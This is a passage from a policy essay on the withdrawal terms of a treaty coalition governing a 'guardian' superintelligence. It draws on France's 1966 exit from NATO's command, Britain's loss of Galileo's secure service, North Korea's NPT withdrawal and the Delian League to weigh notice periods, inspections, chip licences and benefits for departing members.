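Reissuing shares also tempts the remaining members to concentrate control. Six members who need only four shares could expel two more, then lower the threshold again, until very few governments controlled the guardian. The treaty could prevent this by requiring the coalition to replace departed founders with new ones before lowering the threshold.

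### France leaves NATO's command, 1966

The *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson* of 7 March 1966 announced that France would remain in the North Atlantic Treaty but leave NATO's integrated command. De Gaulle wanted allied troops off French soil, and offered to discuss how French forces might cooperate with the allies in a war, especially in Germany.

France set the timetable itself. French troops in Germany were to leave NATO command by 1 July, and 26,000 American and Canadian troops had to leave France by 1 April 1967, according to EBSCO. This gave the Americans nearly thirteen months' notice. France kept both its seat on NATO's council and the treaty's promise of help if someone attacked it.

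Johnson replied that this raised "grave questions" about how the alliance's benefits related to its responsibilities. Theatrum Belli's *Le Général de Gaulle retire la France du commandement intégré de l'OTAN* reproduces a second letter, in which he said he was puzzled that troops who had come at France's invitation could impair its sovereignty. But he decided to withdraw American forces before the deadline. His Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, recalled in Prospect that Johnson did so "simply as a matter of dignity", though Johnson made him ask de Gaulle whether the American war cemeteries should be moved too. NATO moved its headquarters to Belgium. No other ally left the integrated command with France, which rejoined it in 2009.

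France's withdrawal from NATO's military command is the best evidence that a powerful coalition can let a member leave. Circumstances made this easier, because France remained an ally and NATO could move its headquarters and bases elsewhere. France also already had nuclear weapons, so its withdrawal didn't create a new nuclear power.

### Britain loses Galileo's secure service

Galileo, the European Union's satellite-navigation system, has an encrypted signal for governments and armed forces called the Public Regulated Service. In March 2017, Britain gave two years' notice that it would leave the EU. The deadline was extended, and Britain left in January 2020.

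The EU began shutting Britain out of secure work long before that. The UK government's *Technical Note* of May 2018 objected to a European Commission letter suggesting that British involvement in discussions about Galileo's future "could irretrievably compromise the integrity" of the system. The Centre for European Reform (2018) explains that the Commission also didn't want to depend on a non-EU country for an essential part of Galileo.

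The EU excluded British industry from Galileo, and a key facility near Southampton moved to Spain, according to Iptegrity's *Ground control to Mrs May*. Britain had seemed to be in a strong position. Its companies had helped build the satellites' payloads and the secure service's software, and it hosted sensor stations in the South Atlantic. The British government had warned that the exclusion could delay Galileo by up to three years and add up to €1 billion to its cost.

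Britain refused to be merely a user of Galileo's secure service because it couldn't then check that the system was sound. It also wanted to discuss what it had already paid towards the satellites. eoPortal's *UK GNSS Solutions* reports that ministers set aside £92 million to study a British system. They later abandoned the plan to build one like Galileo.

In October 2020, before the post-Brexit transition period was over, the Commission ended Britain's access to Galileo's Public Regulated Service, and Britain's licences ended with it, according to the UK Space Agency's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Public Regulated Service (Galileo) (Revocation) Regulations 2022* (2022). Britain kept access to the open signal that phones use and to warnings about possible collisions in space. It also rejoined Copernicus, the EU's Earth-observation programme, in 2024, according to the UK government's *UK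 involvement in the EU Space Programme*.

A departing member may lose its influence soon after giving notice, because its partners start planning without it. The EU could accept delay and expense to end its dependence on Britain. A guardian coalition that was far ahead of everyone else might do the same with a departing member.

### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it the day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed it needed to wait only one more day. Governments still disagree about whether it legally left.

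North Korea had already expelled the inspectors, and it kept its reactor and the fuel from which it could extract plutonium. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Scher and colleagues observe that the sanctions did not stop North Korea.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let a member prepare to build a bomb while following the rules, then leave with what it needed. A member that left a guardian coalition with trained engineers and chips could be in a similar position. But North Korea's neighbours had no safe way to stop it by force after it left the treaty, whereas a coalition with a guardian AI might have one.

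### May the coalition stop a leaver from building its own?

The safety argument is that a superintelligence is dangerous to everyone wherever it is built, whether or not its builder has left the treaty. If five national projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of their AI, there would be a 23 per cent chance that at least one of them did. If members could escape the ban by leaving, it would bind only those who didn't want to break it.

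Scher and colleagues take this position in their proposed agreement to halt superintelligence. A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice. During that time, it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, so inspectors could certify that it couldn't build dangerous AI. Even after leaving, it would be subject to "protective actions", including military strikes as a last resort, if credible evidence showed that it was trying to build such AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents orderly withdrawal as one way to avoid war, since states might otherwise attack a country that seemed to be racing ahead.

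However, a union that nobody can leave is an empire. The Delian League began as a voluntary alliance against Persia, but when the island of Naxos tried to leave in about 470 BC, Athens besieged it and forced it back. A few years later Thasos rebelled, and Athens made it tear down its walls, surrender its fleet and pay tribute. The rules for leaving the halt are uncomfortably similar, because a departing member would have to give up its chipmaking equipment. For the Netherlands or Japan, that would mean losing a major industry, so their right to leave would have little value. They would also lose influence inside the coalition, because nobody would believe a threat to leave.

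The safety argument is stronger for a universal halt than for a guardian coalition, because the coalition would be forbidding a former member to build what the coalition already has, perhaps to the same design and with some of the same engineers. The coalition could reply that two superintelligences under governments hostile to each other might fight even if each obeyed its owners. That danger is serious, but it is also a reason to make membership worth keeping.

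The coalition could also reply that the departing member accepted the ban when it joined, which an excluded nation never did. That consent has some weight, though less if the coalition has since changed the guardian's mandate or if the voters who consented are long dead.

On balance, I think a member should be free to leave the coalition but not to build a superintelligence afterwards, as long as the coalition treats it no worse than any other outsider. A departing member could stop paying, withdraw its soldiers and data centres, and refuse any part in the guardian's operations. This answers the objection that members can't leave, but the coalition would still have hegemony over them after they left.

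### Terms of departure

A notice period gives the remaining members time to change the key, move their work and settle accounts. But twelve months' notice may be much too long during an intelligence explosion. In that time, the coalition could finish replacing the departing member's contribution, or the departing member could finish a secret project. It would be better to end that member's access to new secrets at once, but keep protecting it and let it leave as soon as inspectors have checked its largest data centres.

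Inspection would have to continue after the departure. North Korea's example suggests that inspectors can't rely on a government's permission to stay. Chips that need regularly renewed licences would help, because the coalition could stop renewing the licences if the former member expelled the coalition's inspectors. Scher and colleagues mention such licences as a barrier to withdrawal, along with putting important computers in third countries that could confiscate them. The former member would find these measures easier to accept if its own inspectors could check that the guardian wasn't working against it.

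A state that keeps some benefits after leaving has less reason to build its own AI. Under Forethought's plan, it could become an outsider in good standing, whose benefits include a fair share of newly valuable resources. In the Dutch example, benefits like these keep E above 0, so the threat to leave remains believable. But if E rises above 0.9, the Netherlands does better by leaving than by protesting, even if the protest would succeed. France kept most of NATO's benefits without prompting a wave of departures, which suggests that the coalition can be fairly generous to states that leave.

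The founders should write these benefits into the treaty, because otherwise the coalition would vote on whether a former member was in good standing, perhaps soon after a bitter quarrel. A court could withdraw the benefits if it found the former member was training a forbidden model. The founders could also include a refund, since a small partner might have paid about $19 billion towards a trillion-dollar training run.

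Expulsion is usually a poor punishment because it frees a member that has broken the rules from its remaining duties. The coalition would do better to suspend the member's vote and keep inspecting its computers.

These terms would only loosely bind the United States. If it left, it would keep half of the project's computers and probably the company that built the guardian. The other eight founders could unlock the weights without it and run them on their own half. There would then be two guardians under rival governments, which the ban on building after departure is meant to prevent. In practice, that ban would apply mainly to the smaller members, so they should negotiate their exit terms before they join, while the project still needs their machines and money.
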